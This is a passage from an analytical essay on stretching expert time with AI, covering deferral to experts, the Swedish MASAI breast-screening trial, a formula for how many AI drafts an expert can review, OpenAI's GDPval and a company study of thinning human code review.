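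Across ten public datasets, the program matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of its expert queries. Part of this saving comes simply from asking at most one expert per case, which cuts queries by at least half with two experts and by over 96% with 26. The experts were also simulated, each perfect on one category and guessing at random on the others, which probably makes it easier to learn whom to ask than it would be with real experts.

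The budget limits how often experts are consulted during training, on cases where the right answer is already known, but not how often the finished system consults one. The method from DeSalvo and colleagues could help a hospital with several specialists learn which one to send each scan to with fewer consultations during training, but it doesn't stretch a single lecturer's hours.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

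The Swedish MASAI trial tested a form of deferral on real patients. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

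In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to display the marks only at the end of their own reading. It separately flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. Radiologists made every final decision.

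| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the other group, with almost the same number of false positives. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the other group. If every reading takes equally long, the 48,444 readings saved would be enough to screen about 42,000 more women with AI support.

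A second radiologist read only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group. The program was calibrated to select a tenth, but a cut-off set elsewhere can select a different share of a new population. Hernström and colleagues note that radiologists called back only 39% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. The low number of false positives therefore depended on experts being willing to overrule the program.

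Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. A stronger test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. They narrowly did, but they couldn't show that AI support reduced them.

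Those rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. So radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. It is mildly reassuring that the extra cancers included no increase in the lowest-grade early form, and that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. But, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

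The trial also can't separate the effect of deferral from that of the other help radiologists received. They knew each risk score and could see the marks, so they may have found the extra cancers more because of the marks than because of how the program allocated second readings. The results come from one AI system, one make of scanner and one screening programme with an unusually low call-back rate.

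MASAI is good evidence that an organisation can move expert time away from routine cases without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence for letting an approximation decide cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Because of that requirement, the workload could have fallen only by about half even if the program had sent nothing for a second reading.

### When the expert checks everything

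Many organisations won't release anything that an expert hasn't approved. Suppose an expert has 40 hours and needs 4 hours to handle a case from scratch, so she can handle 10. A cheap AI model now drafts as many cases as she likes. She takes half an hour to check each draft, and 40% of them are so poor that she has to start again. On average, a finished case takes her 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1 hours, so she can finish 19. In general,

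cases finished = expert's hours / (checking time + share redone × time to do a case from scratch).

Coverage doesn't grow with the number of drafts, because that number isn't in the formula. The expert finishes 19 cases, a good deal better than 10, whether the model writes 50 drafts or 50,000.

Better drafts raise the limit more than faster checking does. If the share she has to redo falls from 40% to 20%, she finishes 30 cases. If checking becomes instantaneous and she still redoes 40%, she finishes 25. If she checks every draft but never has to redo one, she finishes 80. The drafts save her no time if she has to redo more than 87.5% of them.

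The formula assumes that she recognises every bad draft. If she overlooks a fifth of them, she redoes only 32% of the drafts and finishes 22 cases, of which about two are bad. An organisation that judges reviewers by the number of cases they finish will therefore reward carelessness. Overlooking errors is a real risk when an AI model has already suggested an answer. Sánchez reviews studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, after doctors began to use AI routinely, the rate at which they detected growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study compared the same setting before and after the change, so other causes are possible, but anyone running a scheme that relies on an expert's judgement should check that the scheme isn't eroding it.

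An organisation can avoid the limit by letting some drafts through unread. If the unread drafts have a relative value of only 0.1, a thousand of them do as much good as 100 cases handled by the expert, about five times what she achieves by checking everything. If their relative value is negative, checking everything is much better. The organisation needs to know which is true before it insists on full review or drops it, and the expert could give it some idea by spending a few hours on a random audit.

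### Trying the model first

OpenAI has studied the same routine with professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work products such as spreadsheets, designs and slide decks. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time.

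In one of OpenAI's scenarios, an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, asks for another if it isn't good enough, and eventually does the task herself if none is satisfactory. The researchers conclude that this could save time and money compared with an expert working alone. They could estimate costs only for OpenAI's own models.

The formula above gives a rough estimate. The professionals took over an hour to grade each comparison, so we assume that reviewing one draft takes an hour. We also assume that the expert redoes the 52.4% of tasks on which the model lost. A task then takes her 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours on average instead of 7, so in a 40-hour week she finishes between eight and nine tasks instead of between five and six. Even if the model always matched her, she could finish no more than 40, because she would still spend an hour reviewing each draft.

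Asking for a second draft is worthwhile if its chance of being good enough is greater than the review time divided by the time to do the task, which here is 1/7, or about 14%. If second drafts succeeded as often as first drafts, the average would fall to 3.4 hours. They probably succeed less often, because tasks that need one tend to be harder.

This estimate may be too pessimistic because an expert can often repair a draft that is slightly worse than her own work instead of starting again. It may also be too optimistic because the tasks came with complete instructions. In ordinary work, somebody has to find out what the client wants, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The models in the comparison are also more than a year old. A better model would reduce the 52.4% but not necessarily the hour of review, so review would take up a larger share of the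 expert's time.

The review can also be automated. OpenAI trained a model to grade the work, and its preferences matched a human expert's 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two human experts. Automated review removes the limit on coverage, but the grader is another approximation and needs its own audit.

### Software that outgrew its reviewers

Programmers have faced this problem for some time. At most software companies, a colleague reviews each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI tools to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed.

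By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month, and the company's total had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing code had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests.

The company relaxed its standard of review. If it had kept the earlier standard, reviewers would have held output back. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

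Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume shows that pull requests with a reviewer's comment grew only about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Those that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. If the company had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, it could have increased its output only about 1.7 times at that pace of commenting.

This fits the formula's prediction that careful review grows with the number of experts and hardly at all with the number of drafts. But the typical reviewer commented on only about three pull requests a month, both before and after the change, and almost certainly had time for more. Reviewers may have commented less because the code needed less comment, because an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points, or because they preferred to write code. The limit in this company was probably how much attention people chose to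 give to review, which a manager may be able to change.

The thinner review did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that only undid an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that neither measure captures security holes, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. Such problems could take longer than two weeks to appear.

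The gain in output is also less certain than the doubling suggests. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the comparison isn't randomised. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Pull requests became larger, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Nobody measured how much the extra code was worth. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on their use. Its spending per pull request on one of them, Claude Code, rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

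The company now has a large and growing group of changes that no human has read, and the available measures are too coarse to show what they contain. Senior engineers could review a random sample of those changes each month as carefully as they would have in 2024. Three hundred clean reviews would suggest that no more than about 1% of the unread changes contain a serious fault. If the engineers found several faults, they could compare the faulty changes with the sound ones and decide which kinds a person should read before release.
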